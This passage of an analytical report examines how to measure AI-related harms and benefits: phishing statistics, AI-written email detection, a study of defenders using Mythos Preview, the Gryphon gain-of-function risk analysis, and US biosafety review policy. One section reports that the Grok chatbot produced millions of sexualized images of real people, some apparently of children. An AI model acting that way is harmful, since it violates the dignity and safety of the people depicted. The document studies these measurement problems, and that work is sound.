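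An interested party could also manipulate the data. BitcoinAbuse accepted anything typed into a form, so a few people with a script could have added hundreds of reports a week, enough to distort a jump of 722. Moving AbuseIPDB's count by a million would take far more effort, unless the person controlled a large network of reporting software. A regulator who commissions such a study could ask the researchers to register the event date, the window and the data source before they see the counts. The regulator could also ask them to report the gap at several later dates as well as the immediate jump, and to count only reports from organizations that contributed throughout the period.

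## Better baselines for before-and-after studies

The ChatGPT cybercrime study used the trend before November 2022 as its baseline and had no comparison series. Some before-and-after claims have a weaker baseline, such as a single earlier count, while others have a stronger one because the researchers compared against text or companies that the new AI could hardly have affected.

Late in 2023, the security company SlashNext announced that phishing emails had increased by 1,265% since ChatGPT's release. Security Boulevard's *SlashNext* (2023) reports that the company analyzed billions of threats from the last quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so at most two months of the data predate its release, too few to show whether phishing was already rising. SlashNext's chief executive said the company's research showed criminals were using tools like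 ChatGPT, and that such a large rise at the time of its release "is not a coincidence".

A 1,265% rise means 13.65 times as many emails. But a security company counts only what its own products catch, so the total also depends on how many customers it has and how good its software is. If SlashNext's customers had tripled and its software had caught twice the share of phishing emails, each customer would have been sent about 2.3 times as many. Phishing may well have increased, but the figure doesn't show by how much or why. A company that sells protection could also get an alarming number from accurate counts by starting in a quiet quarter.

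### Emails from before ChatGPT

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, studied how much malicious email AI writes, a narrower question for which a good baseline exists. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, they analyzed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They could not know whether AI wrote any particular email, but people almost certainly wrote the ones sent before ChatGPT's release. The share of those earlier emails that a detector labels as AI-written is therefore its false-alarm rate.

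The researchers ran three detectors and tested them on the early emails and on emails they had generated with AI themselves. With both error rates, analysts can correct a detector's raw result:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate can vary a lot between kinds of text. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applied one detection method to scientific papers written before such AI existed and wrongly put the AI-written share at 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for other papers. If a detector catches 90% of AI text and flags 30% of a new batch, the corrected AI-written share is 22% with the higher false-alarm rate and 32% with the lower one. Spam and business fraud emails therefore each need their own baseline.

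Using their most precise detector, Hao and colleagues estimated that AI wrote at least 51% of spam by April 2025. For business email compromise, in which a criminal typically asks a senior employee to transfer money, the figure was at least 14%. These estimates assume that human writing has not changed since 2022. If people have picked up AI's phrasing, the detector would now mistake more human emails for AI-written ones, and the estimates could be too high. They could also be too low, because the sample contains only emails that Barracuda caught, and AI may help emails get past filters.

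Even a perfect detector would measure how much criminals use AI, not how much harm it adds. A 51% AI share means total spam has roughly doubled if criminals still send as much human-written spam as before, but the total has not changed if AI-written spam has only replaced spam they would have written themselves.

AI may also have little effect on how often an email succeeds. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the AI-written emails as more formal and grammatical but no more urgent, and concludes that attackers mainly use AI to refine their wording. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested 7,700 participants and found that emails AI had tailored to the recipient got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. Generic emails got similar numbers of clicks whether people or AI had written them, so AI wording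 alone seems to matter much less than personalization. The 51% figure does not separate emails that AI only reworded from emails that AI personalized.

### When access opens and then closes

Researchers can also study what happens when people gain access to a capability and then lose it. If the capability causes a harm, the harm should rise and then fall. To produce the same pattern, an unrelated cause would have to come and go at the same times. Companies rarely withdraw a capability, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owns the social network X, partly did so in January 2026.

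Users of X could ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter a photo, and Grok would post the result publicly. On December 31, 2025, Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress women and children in photos surged. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million Grok images from December 31 to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, based on data from the analytics company Tweet Binder.

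Two organizations estimated how many images were sexualized:

| Who counted | What they examined | What they counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 525,000 images from January 1 to 7, sorted by AI with some manual checks | Sexualized images of women | At least 1.8 million (41%) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | Random sample of 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of men, women or children, including in swimwear | About 3 million (65%) |

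The Center's sample included 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, which The Decoder reports scales up to an estimated 23,338 across X. Because the estimate is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone means the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

X limited Grok's image tools to paying users on January 8. The separate Grok app remained open to everyone, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On January 14, xAI announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing for any X user, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

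Conger and colleagues report that the first restriction significantly reduced the number of images. After the second, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. But Conger and colleagues give no count for the period after January 8, and the Center's sample ends that day, so the evidence that the number of images rose is much better than the evidence that it fell.

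A fall on X would also not prove that total harm fell. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* reports that after X's first restriction, anyone could still make such images on Grok's website without logging in. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies a 4chan board where users request and share sexualized AI images of real people, so some of the demand could have moved there. Old images also continue to cause harm. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on January 15.

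The opening date is uncertain too. Grok was already making images before Musk's post, so the fourteenfold increase reflects publicity as well as access. A better study would have counted images on X, Grok's own site and rival forums, along with victims' requests for help, for several months using the same method throughout. CIR collected 1,625 abusive requests from one hour on January 7 by searching for keywords. A later search for the same words could show a fall just because users had changed their wording.

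### Firms with and without Mythos Preview

Nudifying images of real people has almost no protective use, so there was never much doubt that this capability raises risk. The effect of finding software flaws is harder to judge, but public records cover both defense and attack. Software makers publish flaws, usually with a fix, and security organizations list the flaws that attackers have used.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave its Mythos Preview model to large US organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, to find flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 of these organizations with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic had barred from its models since September 2025. This design, called difference-in-differences, uses the change among firms without access as the baseline for the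 change among firms with it. For example, if disclosures triple at firms with the model and rise by half at firms without it, the estimated effect is a doubling.

| Measure for firms with access | Before access | Comparison group | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published per firm per month | 29 | Chinese firms | +120% |
| Flaws published per firm per month, to May 2026 | 29 | 26 large non-Chinese firms | +40% |
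| Share of flaws exploited within a month | 1.4% | Chinese firms | −0.9 points |
| Share of flaws exploited within three months | 1.9% | 26 large non-Chinese firms | −1.2 points |
| Number of flaws exploited within three months | About 6.5 a month in total | 26 large non-Chinese firms | None detected |

The design passes some checks. The two groups followed similar trends before access began, and the method found no effect for a pretend launch date in April 2025. Software makers also took no longer to fix flaws that outside researchers reported.

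The size of the increase depends heavily on the comparison group, though. The non-Chinese firms could use the best public American models, and the comparison with them covers only the first two months. Glasswing also affected both groups to some extent. After the launch, independent researchers who had specialized in the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' software. That raised disclosures in the non-Chinese comparison group, which would make the estimated effect too small.

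### Fewer exploited flaws, or just more flaws

Mosk found that the share of flaws that attackers exploited fell by about two-thirds, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. The 13 firms used to publish about 377 flaws a month, and attackers exploited roughly 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms publish 470 more a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 0.8% even though no attacks were prevented. A company could therefore claim credit for making software safer by reporting only the share.

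Mosk acknowledges this and treats the fall in the share as suggestive. The result is still mildly good news, because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, and there is no sign that they exploited the extra flaws. But the counts are so small that they rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Attackers also did not have Mythos Preview, so the study tests what happens when defenders get a powerful model first, not when everyone has it.

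Figures for the whole software industry show a similar pattern. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 serious flaws from 21 major organizations in June 2026 and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before Mythos Preview was announced. It cautions that greater interest in looking for flaws may explain part of the increase. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report for the security company VulnCheck, found that published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. They had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI help.

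Garrity also found that the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Attackers may have become faster, but a surge in publications can also lower the median without any change in their speed, because more of the flaws available to them are recent. VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* cites a Google report that gives a mean time to exploitation of minus seven days, which means attackers often strike before a fix exists. That mean comes from a different set of flaws, so it cannot be compared with Garrity's medians to show a trend.

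The number of exploited flaws also depends on who keeps the list. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted 495, while Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 239 and gives 82 for the US government's official list. Lists also grow when reporting improves. Garrity links much of the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to security companies cataloging more flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a program for building websites.

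Data on patching are weaker still. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026), citing Verizon's annual data breach study, reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and that the median time organizations take to install patches had risen from 32 days. Many flaws have no published fix. Garrity notes that only 126 of about 23,000 findings that Anthropic reported had become published flaws.

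### What a convincing study would need

The comparison would be stronger if the order of access were random. Anthropic extended Glasswing to roughly 150 more organizations in June 2026. If it had chosen the order by lottery among suitable applicants, evaluators could have compared early and late recipients without worrying that Anthropic had picked the firms with the best security teams first. Later recipients would still benefit from researchers moving to their software, so the study should track those researchers too.

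Researchers should count attacks from one list whose contributors stay the same throughout the study, and publish the result from a second list as a check. The Glasswing firms' security teams detect some of the attacks on their products, so at least one list should come from outside those firms.

Researchers should also state in advance how long they will wait for effects to appear. The attacks of mid-2026 may have used flaws that criminals found long before April. For flaws in Chinese products, the first evidence of exploitation appears a median of 175 days after publication, so a three-month window misses most of it. Short studies also have little statistical power. The Glasswing firms publish about four flaws a month that attackers are already using, or 24 over six months. That number would have to fall by more than half before researchers could distinguish the change from chance. Waiting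 a year or two would help, but by then attackers may have similar models, and the study would no longer measure the situation it was designed for.

Harm prevented is the hardest quantity to estimate. Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have found and used it. If attackers would have exploited 1.7% of the 470 extra flaws, the same rate as before, Glasswing would keep them from exploiting about eight flaws a month. If AI mostly finds flaws that attackers would never have noticed, and the rate is 0.1%, the number would be about one every two months. Researchers would then have to adjust for users who do not install the fix, subtract any attacks that publication caused, and multiply by the damage per attack.

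The backlog of flaws that AI has found but software makers have not yet fixed could narrow that range by showing how often attackers discover such flaws independently. An outside body could hold a dated, confidential copy of the list and count how many of its flaws appear in real attacks before the fix comes out. If the company kept the only copy, it could add flaws that attackers had already used and claim to have found them first.

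## The 2015-16 risk-benefit analysis of gain-of-function research

When the US government reviewed gain-of-function research, the harm that the research could prevent was also the hardest thing to estimate. Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as easier transmission. In 2012, two groups reported that a few mutations had enabled the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, the animals that best represent flu in humans. Selgelid (2016) summarizes the dispute that followed in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that the government commissioned. Supporters said the work would help people spot dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics doubted those benefits and feared that the viruses might escape or that someone might copy the work to make a weapon.

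In 2014, federal laboratories had several accidents involving dangerous pathogens. None involved gain-of-function experiments, but on October 17 the government paused new funding for projects likely to make certain viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for advice on how to judge such projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to study their risks and benefits for the board. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, the contract was worth $1.1 million and the draft report ran to 1,001 pages. Gryphon published the draft in December 2015 and the final version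 in April 2016.

### What the board asked for

NSABB's *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) gave Gryphon 12 principles. Gryphon was to examine the consequences of not doing the research, compare it with safer ways of getting the same information, and include unlikely disasters. The board asked Gryphon to try to express risks and benefits in the same terms, though it acknowledged that this might not always be possible. It suggested, for example, modeling the effect on public health if an experiment led to a vaccine sooner. The board's chair warned, in NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2015), that the results alone would not settle whether a particular study should go ahead.

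The study had three parts, according to *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), a presentation by the scientist who led the study. Gryphon built a quantitative model of laboratory accidents and assessed theft and misuse partly quantitatively and the benefits qualitatively.

In the risk assessment, Gryphon estimated how much modifying a virus would change the risk compared with work on the unmodified virus. In the benefit assessment, it examined what the research would add to what other methods could achieve. Both comparisons are needed to determine whether a capability raises or reduces risk. Unmodified viruses were a sensible baseline because many of the alternative methods use them.

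### From a laboratory accident to a pandemic

The accident model follows a chain of events:

1. **A laboratory worker becomes infected.** Gryphon used fault trees, diagrams that work backward from an infection to the combinations of human error and equipment failure that could cause it. Interviews with laboratory staff filled gaps in the published data.
2. **The worker starts a local outbreak.** A computer model simulated the spread from person to person, allowing for the chance that an infected person infects nobody.
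3. **The outbreak escapes local control.** The model included public health measures such as keeping people apart.
4. **A pandemic causes illness and death.** Another model estimated how many people around the world would fall ill and die.

The risk is the product of the steps:

expected deaths = chance of infection × chance of local outbreak × chance of escape × deaths in a pandemic

*A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) gives the draft's figures for seasonal flu. About 2% of infected workers would start a local outbreak, and about 20% of those outbreaks would become a pandemic. So about 0.4% of laboratory infections, or one in 250, would lead to a pandemic.

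The chance of an initial infection depends heavily on the laboratory's precautions. Laboratories have four biosafety levels, and level 4 is the strictest. The next table compares each kind of work with seasonal flu research.

| Virus | Biosafety level | Relative chance of infection (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu | 2 | 1 |
| Pandemic flu | 3 | 0.10 (0.07–0.15) |
| Bird flu | 3 | 0.43 (0.21–0.90), mostly infections of wild birds |
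| SARS coronavirus | 3 | 0.03 (0.02–0.04) |
| MERS coronavirus | 3 | 0.01 (0.006–0.02) |

### Which modifications raised risk most

Modifications affect different steps in the chain, so Gryphon could estimate them separately.

| Modification | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Easier transmission | More outbreaks escape control, and a pandemic usually reaches more people |
| Escape from existing immunity | Similar to easier transmission, for flu strains that many people have immunity to |
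| Greater deadliness | More deaths in a pandemic, but no change in the chance of one |
| Drug resistance | More deaths, but only in wealthy countries with large drug stockpiles |
| Growth to higher concentrations in the laboratory | A higher chance that a worker becomes infected |

The size of each effect depends on the starting strain. Bird flu strains found in nature do not spread well enough between people to cause a pandemic, so easier transmission raises their risk greatly, and no other single change raises it at all. Easier transmission also increased risk the most for the coronaviruses. Growth to higher concentrations made little practical difference because scientists have little need for it.

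The most dangerous result in the analysis was a flu virus that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected. Such a virus would pose a greater risk than any known natural strain.

A month later, in a second presentation with the same title, Casagrande (2016) showed how a funder could use the results to judge a single experiment. Suppose researchers want to alter a recent seasonal flu strain so that people's existing immunity no longer recognizes it. The model suggests that an outbreak would be two to three times as likely to escape control and that a pandemic could kill ten times as many people. Multiplying the two gives a 20- to 30-fold increase in risk.

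Better precautions could offset much of this increase. If moving the work from level 2 to level 3 cut the chance of infection to a tenth (the table's figure for pandemic flu), the increase would shrink to two- or threefold.

It is also unclear whether a laboratory-caused epidemic of seasonal flu would add to that year's usual deaths or replace some of them. If it mostly replaced them, even a 30-fold increase in risk could cause few extra deaths.

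### Why the risks were relative

NIH had asked Gryphon for absolute risks, such as the number of expected deaths per year of research. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that too much data was missing to estimate these. Human error accounts for most of the risk. In one scenario, the chance that a worker would respond incorrectly to an exhaust fan's failure alarm was about 30 times the chance that the fan would fail. But Gryphon found only one source that measured human error directly in biological laboratories, so it mostly borrowed error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

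As with the forecasts of worm damage, an error that multiplies both risks by the same factor cancels out of their ratio but not their difference. Gryphon could therefore estimate how many times riskier a modified strain was without knowing the chance of a laboratory infection, provided that staff took the same care with both strains. But a funder who wants to weigh the risk against lives saved needs the number of added deaths, which depends on that chance, so a 25-fold increase could mean a tiny fraction of one expected death or thousands of expected deaths.

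Gryphon made one rough absolute estimate. It knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories over 20 years, but assumed that three had gone unreported. Three infections in 20 years is 0.15 a year, and if 0.4% of them led to a pandemic, one would occur about every 1,700 years. Gryphon gave a range of 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz found it hard to believe that so many laboratories had had no infections, and criticized Gryphon for ignoring accident records from laboratories that handle other dangerous pathogens. He also argued that a long interval between pandemics can make research sound safe even though the consequences of a pandemic would be enormous.

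Klotz therefore used Gryphon's numbers to calculate expected deaths from research on bird flu that can spread through the air between mammals:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chance of infection per laboratory per year, seasonal flu | 3 in 2,000, or 0.15% |
| Multiplied by 0.03, for precautions like those in SARS research | 0.0045% |
| Multiplied by 0.4%, the chance that an infection causes a pandemic | 0.000018% |
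| Deaths if 25% of the world is infected and 5% of those people die | About 90 million |
| Expected deaths per laboratory per year | About 16 |

This calculation shows why a very small probability can still matter, but the result depends on poorly supported inputs. The 0.4% comes from seasonal flu, which many people have some immunity to, so it may be too low for a new virus. Nobody knew the fatality rate either. Klotz mentions estimates for natural bird flu ranging from a fraction of 1% to 60%. A rate of 0.5% would give 1.6 deaths per laboratory per year, and a rate of 60% would give nearly 200.

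Klotz suspected that the true figure was 50 times higher, at about 820, because a single infected researcher can start a pandemic without a separate local outbreak first. This correction is probably too large, because Gryphon's low estimate of the chance of a local outbreak appears to reflect the monitoring and isolation of laboratory staff, which would still prevent some infected researchers from passing on the virus.

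### Theft and misuse

Accident models cannot estimate how often someone will steal a virus or deliberately release one. Gryphon reviewed past malicious acts and the security of high-containment laboratories to decide which threats were plausible, then used the accident model to estimate the consequences. Once an outbreak is under way, the cause of the first infection makes little difference. But someone secretly infected outside the laboratory is much more likely to start an outbreak than a worker whose employer monitors their health.

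Gryphon then calculated that such an event would have to happen only once every 50 to 200 years to be as dangerous as accidents. This threshold is useful because an official can judge whether the true rate is likely to be above or below it without estimating the rate precisely. Gryphon concluded from past thefts that security deserved as much attention as safety.

Gryphon also considered whether publishing the research would help someone cause harm. It counted information as a risk only if it was dual-use and not already published. Little risk remained for flu because scientists had already published most of the relevant methods. More remained for coronaviruses, but a lack of good laboratory models was holding that work back. Gryphon's standard has the same weakness as comparing each new AI model only with the previous one, because every publication lowers the apparent risk of the next. Tom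 Inglesby, a biosecurity expert who reviewed the study for the board, pointed out that new experiments would create new information risks.

### Benefits compared with alternatives

To assess benefits, Gryphon collected the published arguments for and against the research and contacted the people who had made them. It also interviewed researchers and people who work on vaccines, drugs and disease surveillance. Gryphon Scientific's *Additional Interview Data* (2016) reports 86 interviews across the whole project. For each claimed benefit, Gryphon asked whether another method could provide it, such as computer analysis, experiments with parts of a virus, or work with weakened or unmodified strains. Some of these methods carry almost no safety risk.

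| Purpose | Gryphon's assessment of gain-of-function research |
|---|---|
| Producing enough flu vaccine | Essential, and the only way to improve production in the near term |
| Developing and approving new drugs | Essential for testing whether viruses can become resistant |
| Advising doctors on existing flu drugs | Helpful, but other methods may also work |
| Judging which animal flu viruses could cause a pandemic | Other data contributes more, but it is particularly helpful when a virus first emerges |
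| Animal models of coronavirus diseases | Essential for studying the disease and for later stages of vaccine and drug development |

These comparisons are more informative than a general statement that the research is valuable, because they show that the most useful experiments are not always the most dangerous. For example, boosting a virus's growth for vaccine production adds much less pandemic risk than making bird flu transmissible between people.

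Describing benefits in words makes it hard to tell how much more valuable one is than another. An official could not tell from the word "critical" whether a benefit was worth 100 lives or a million. In January, Casagrande's summary called flu research "uniquely critical" only for vaccine production and new drugs. In February, he listed five kinds of flu experiments as having critical benefits, including those that increase transmissibility.

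The interviews may also have made the benefits look larger. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2016) record that David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, asked whether Gryphon had spoken to scientists who avoid gain-of-function work. A Gryphon researcher replied that all the interviewees used both gain-of-function and alternative methods, and that scientists who used only alternatives had mostly not responded to interview requests. Inglesby thought the account of the benefits was overstated and mainly reflected the views of the research's supporters. Anyone who commissions such a study could influence its conclusions by choosing whom to interview.

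### Numbers for risks and words for benefits

The difference most likely arose because researchers already had ways to model accidents and epidemics, and could count the harm that follows from a laboratory infection. The path from an experiment to a life saved is longer and more varied. A finding might save lives by improving a vaccine, but only if a manufacturer uses it, regulators approve the result and an outbreak occurs while the knowledge is still useful. The board had anticipated in its framework that some benefits would depend on other events and take a long time.

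A hypothetical calculation shows what a common unit would have required. Klotz's estimate of about 16 deaths per laboratory per year comes to 1,640 expected deaths for ten laboratories over ten years. Suppose this research had a 2% chance of making a pandemic vaccine available a month sooner, that there was a 50% chance of a pandemic while the finding was useful, and that the extra month would save 200,000 lives. The expected benefit would be

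0.02 × 0.5 × 200,000 = 2,000 lives

The research would then save more lives than it took. If the chance of speeding up the vaccine were 1%, it would save only 1,000 lives and raise risk overall. If safer methods offered a 1.5% chance of speeding up the vaccine, the research would add only half a percentage point, or 500 lives.

The sign therefore depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Rough estimates would still have shown how valuable the research had to be to justify its risks, much as Gryphon showed how often thefts had to happen to match accidents. According to the minutes, the board's working group found the study generally thorough and rigorous, but noted that the risks and benefits were difficult to compare because they were expressed in different terms.

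### The dispute over the baseline

Gryphon's draft summary often compared modified strains with the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic. Casagrande explained that few people were then talking about halting funding for work on the natural 1918 virus, so that virus seemed a reasonable limit on acceptable risk. Inglesby objected that funders should not accept experiments that could start a deadly pandemic unless the benefits were extraordinary and could not be obtained any other way.

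Whether an experiment looked relatively risky could depend on the virus chosen for comparison. According to the January results, a bird flu virus altered to spread between people would be far riskier than natural bird flu, but less risky than the 1918 virus if it killed fewer than 5% of the people it infected. An applicant could report the comparison with the 1918 virus and an opponent the comparison with natural bird flu, and both would be accurate.

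Gryphon also revised the 1918 comparison because many people now have some immunity to that virus from a related strain that caused the 2009 pandemic. Another historical strain then ranked as the most dangerous natural one. The revision also changed which modifications significantly raised the risk from historical pandemic strains, from only drug resistance in January to drug resistance, easier transmission and escape from immunity by February.

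Other reviewers also thought the baseline was wrong. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the 2012 ferret experiments, said the model left out extra precautions like those in his own laboratory and relied on a hypothetical estimate of absolute risk, since nobody had recorded a laboratory infection with the relevant viruses. Steve Eubank, an epidemic modeler at Virginia Tech, pointed out that a laboratory that does no gain-of-function research has no chance of an accident with such a virus, so the relative increase is infinite. He also warned that the model's estimates of the size of disasters might be wrong because it treated related events as independent.

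Casagrande replied that no strain makes a good benchmark, because funders have never agreed how much risk is acceptable. He asked whether it made sense to stop funding work on a modified virus while paying for riskier work on a natural one. He wanted officials to set a maximum risk for each level of laboratory containment, whatever the pathogen. Such a limit would identify projects that are too dangerous, but a project below it could still cause more harm than it prevents.

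To get better data, Ritterson and Casagrande also proposed a national database of laboratory accidents and near misses, modeled on the one US aviation regulators set up after a 1974 crash, and about $5 million a year for safety research and tracking. The 2016 working group draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* urged the government to consider such a system. But the White House guidance that followed in January 2017 dealt with how agencies should review individual projects and did not address the missing data.

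### Selgelid's ethical analysis

Better data would not answer every question about whether to fund an experiment, because people can reasonably disagree about which of two risks is worse even when the expected number of deaths is the same. Klotz compared his 16 expected deaths a year with a medical study expected to kill 16 volunteers a year, which no ethics board would approve. His figure, however, represents a chance of about one in 5.6 million that a laboratory will cause 90 million deaths in a given year.

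Selgelid considers such disagreements part of the decision. He proposes eight principles for judging gain-of-function research:

- The importance of the research question.
- Whether the benefits are likely to outweigh the risks.
- Whether the researchers have minimized the risks and found no equally useful but safer method.
- How manageable the remaining risks are.
- Whether the people who bear the risks also benefit.
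- Whether the decision reflects the public's values and attitude to risk.
- The quality of the evidence.
- How far other countries accept the research.

Selgelid treats these principles as matters of degree, and a study's overall position falls on a spectrum from clearly acceptable to clearly unacceptable. The principle about who benefits addresses fairness, which expected harm leaves out. A pandemic could kill people anywhere, while a new vaccine might reach mainly wealthy countries, so two projects with the same expected harm and benefit could differ in how fair they are.

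The principles do not have weights, so two reviewers could agree about all of a project's features but disagree about whether to fund it, as with Sandia's scores for pathogen research. Selgelid argues that the weights should come from the public as far as possible, and he calls for evidence about how people value different outcomes and how much risk they will accept. The Gryphon study did not set out to provide that evidence.

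## Project review in the life sciences as a template for AI

After the Gryphon study, US officials had numerical estimates of some risks but only qualitative assessments of the benefits. They chose to review each project before funding it, asking whether its benefits justified its risks. Some proposals for regulating AI would similarly require developers to justify a model with dangerous capabilities to outside reviewers before training or releasing it.

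### The 2016 criteria and the 2017 framework

In a draft report of May 2016, NSABB's working group concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function studies needed extra review. These were studies that could produce a pathogen likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The group also thought that some studies should not go ahead, and that oversight should cover private research as well as federally funded work.

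The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, set up a review framework in 2017. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress, and GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) explains how the review works. The agency considering a grant first decides whether the research is "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use a pathogen of this kind that someone has enhanced. If so, it refers the proposal to a panel of specialists from across the department, who apply eight criteria:

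- Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
- The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
- No equally effective method could answer the question with less risk.
- The researchers and their institution can work safely and respond quickly to accidents.
- They will communicate the results responsibly.
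- The type of funding allows continuing oversight.
- The research is ethically justifiable.

The requirement that the pathogen be a credible pandemic threat is a test of benefit, because studying a dangerous virus helps people prepare only if something like it could appear outside the laboratory. The criteria have no weights, and risks and benefits have no common unit. The panel's recommendation is not binding, so the agency considering the grant makes the final decision.

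### Four projects reviewed

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the department that coordinates the panel, publishes a list of every project the panel has reviewed, *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*.

| Year referred | Project | Panel's verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could spread through the air | Acceptable with changes | Funded; support has ended |
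| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread between mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funded; support ended in August 2020 |
| 2019 | A network of flu research centers | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Other work funded until March 2021 |
| 2024 | Undisclosed | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Nothing funded |

On this account, the department refused one project entirely and part of another. GAO reports instead that the panel found the 2019 proposal acceptable with extra safety measures, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. Because the official accounts of the 2019 verdict disagree, outsiders have little chance of working out how the panel applied its criteria.

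The panel's count of four projects is small compared with the 21 affected by the 2014 funding pause, although the pause had a somewhat different scope. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that NIH supported about 200 to 300 projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by separate policies on dual-use research. Most of those did not involve making a pathogen more dangerous, so that figure does not show how many cases the panel missed. But the panel's count leaves out any project that researchers changed to avoid review. An NIH committee that screens proposals can offer them that option, and nobody publishes how often they take it.

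GAO found that the department shares much of this information with other federal officials but not with the public. For example, its agencies report to the White House on the risks of dual-use projects and the steps taken to reduce them. Food and Drug Administration officials said they do not publish such details because nothing requires them to, while officials at two other agencies supported publishing general information. GAO recommended that the department publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the safety measures and the number of higher-risk projects, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

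### What GAO found about benefits

GAO also reviewed 11 publications and seven policy reports and interviewed eight experts to find out what the research had achieved. Most sources agreed that it had improved scientific understanding of pathogens and could be dangerous, but they disagreed on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

The experts split four to four on that question. One supporter said that the research had helped scientists grow the COVID-19 virus quickly in cells to test a vaccine. An opponent replied that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a strain made in a laboratory will appear in nature. The even split is weak evidence of scientific opinion, because GAO chose four of the eight experts to represent both sides equally. Seven of the 11 publications were commentaries, so much of the written evidence was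 also opinion.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a benefit. Some sources include contributions to knowledge that vaccine developers use years later. Others count a benefit only if developers used the experiment directly. Neither approach gives the effect on expected harm, which depends on when the vaccine would have arrived without the experiment. An experiment could contribute directly to a vaccine that other methods would have produced just as soon, or contribute indirectly to one and bring it forward by a year.

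The harm is no better measured. None of GAO's sources identified an outbreak that had definitely come from this research, though some thought COVID-19 might have, and one expert was convinced it had.

The panel asked for changes to increase the benefits of the two bird flu projects approved in 2018. Both projects have ended, but ASPR does not report whether they produced the promised benefits.

### From case-by-case review to a list of bans

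In May 2024, the White House issued a policy that combined oversight of dual-use research with oversight of enhanced pathogens. Agencies had until May 2025 to adapt their rules. On May 5, 2025, an executive order required officials to revise or replace the policy, and in June NIH suspended funding for projects that might involve what the order called "dangerous gain-of-function research".

The replacement came from the United States Government (2026) in its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20. It bans federal funding for research that aims at any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the research could also seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

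- making a pathogen or toxin more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- helping it resist treatment or avoid detection;
- making it hardier or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more vulnerable to it;
- re-creating one that is extinct or eradicated.

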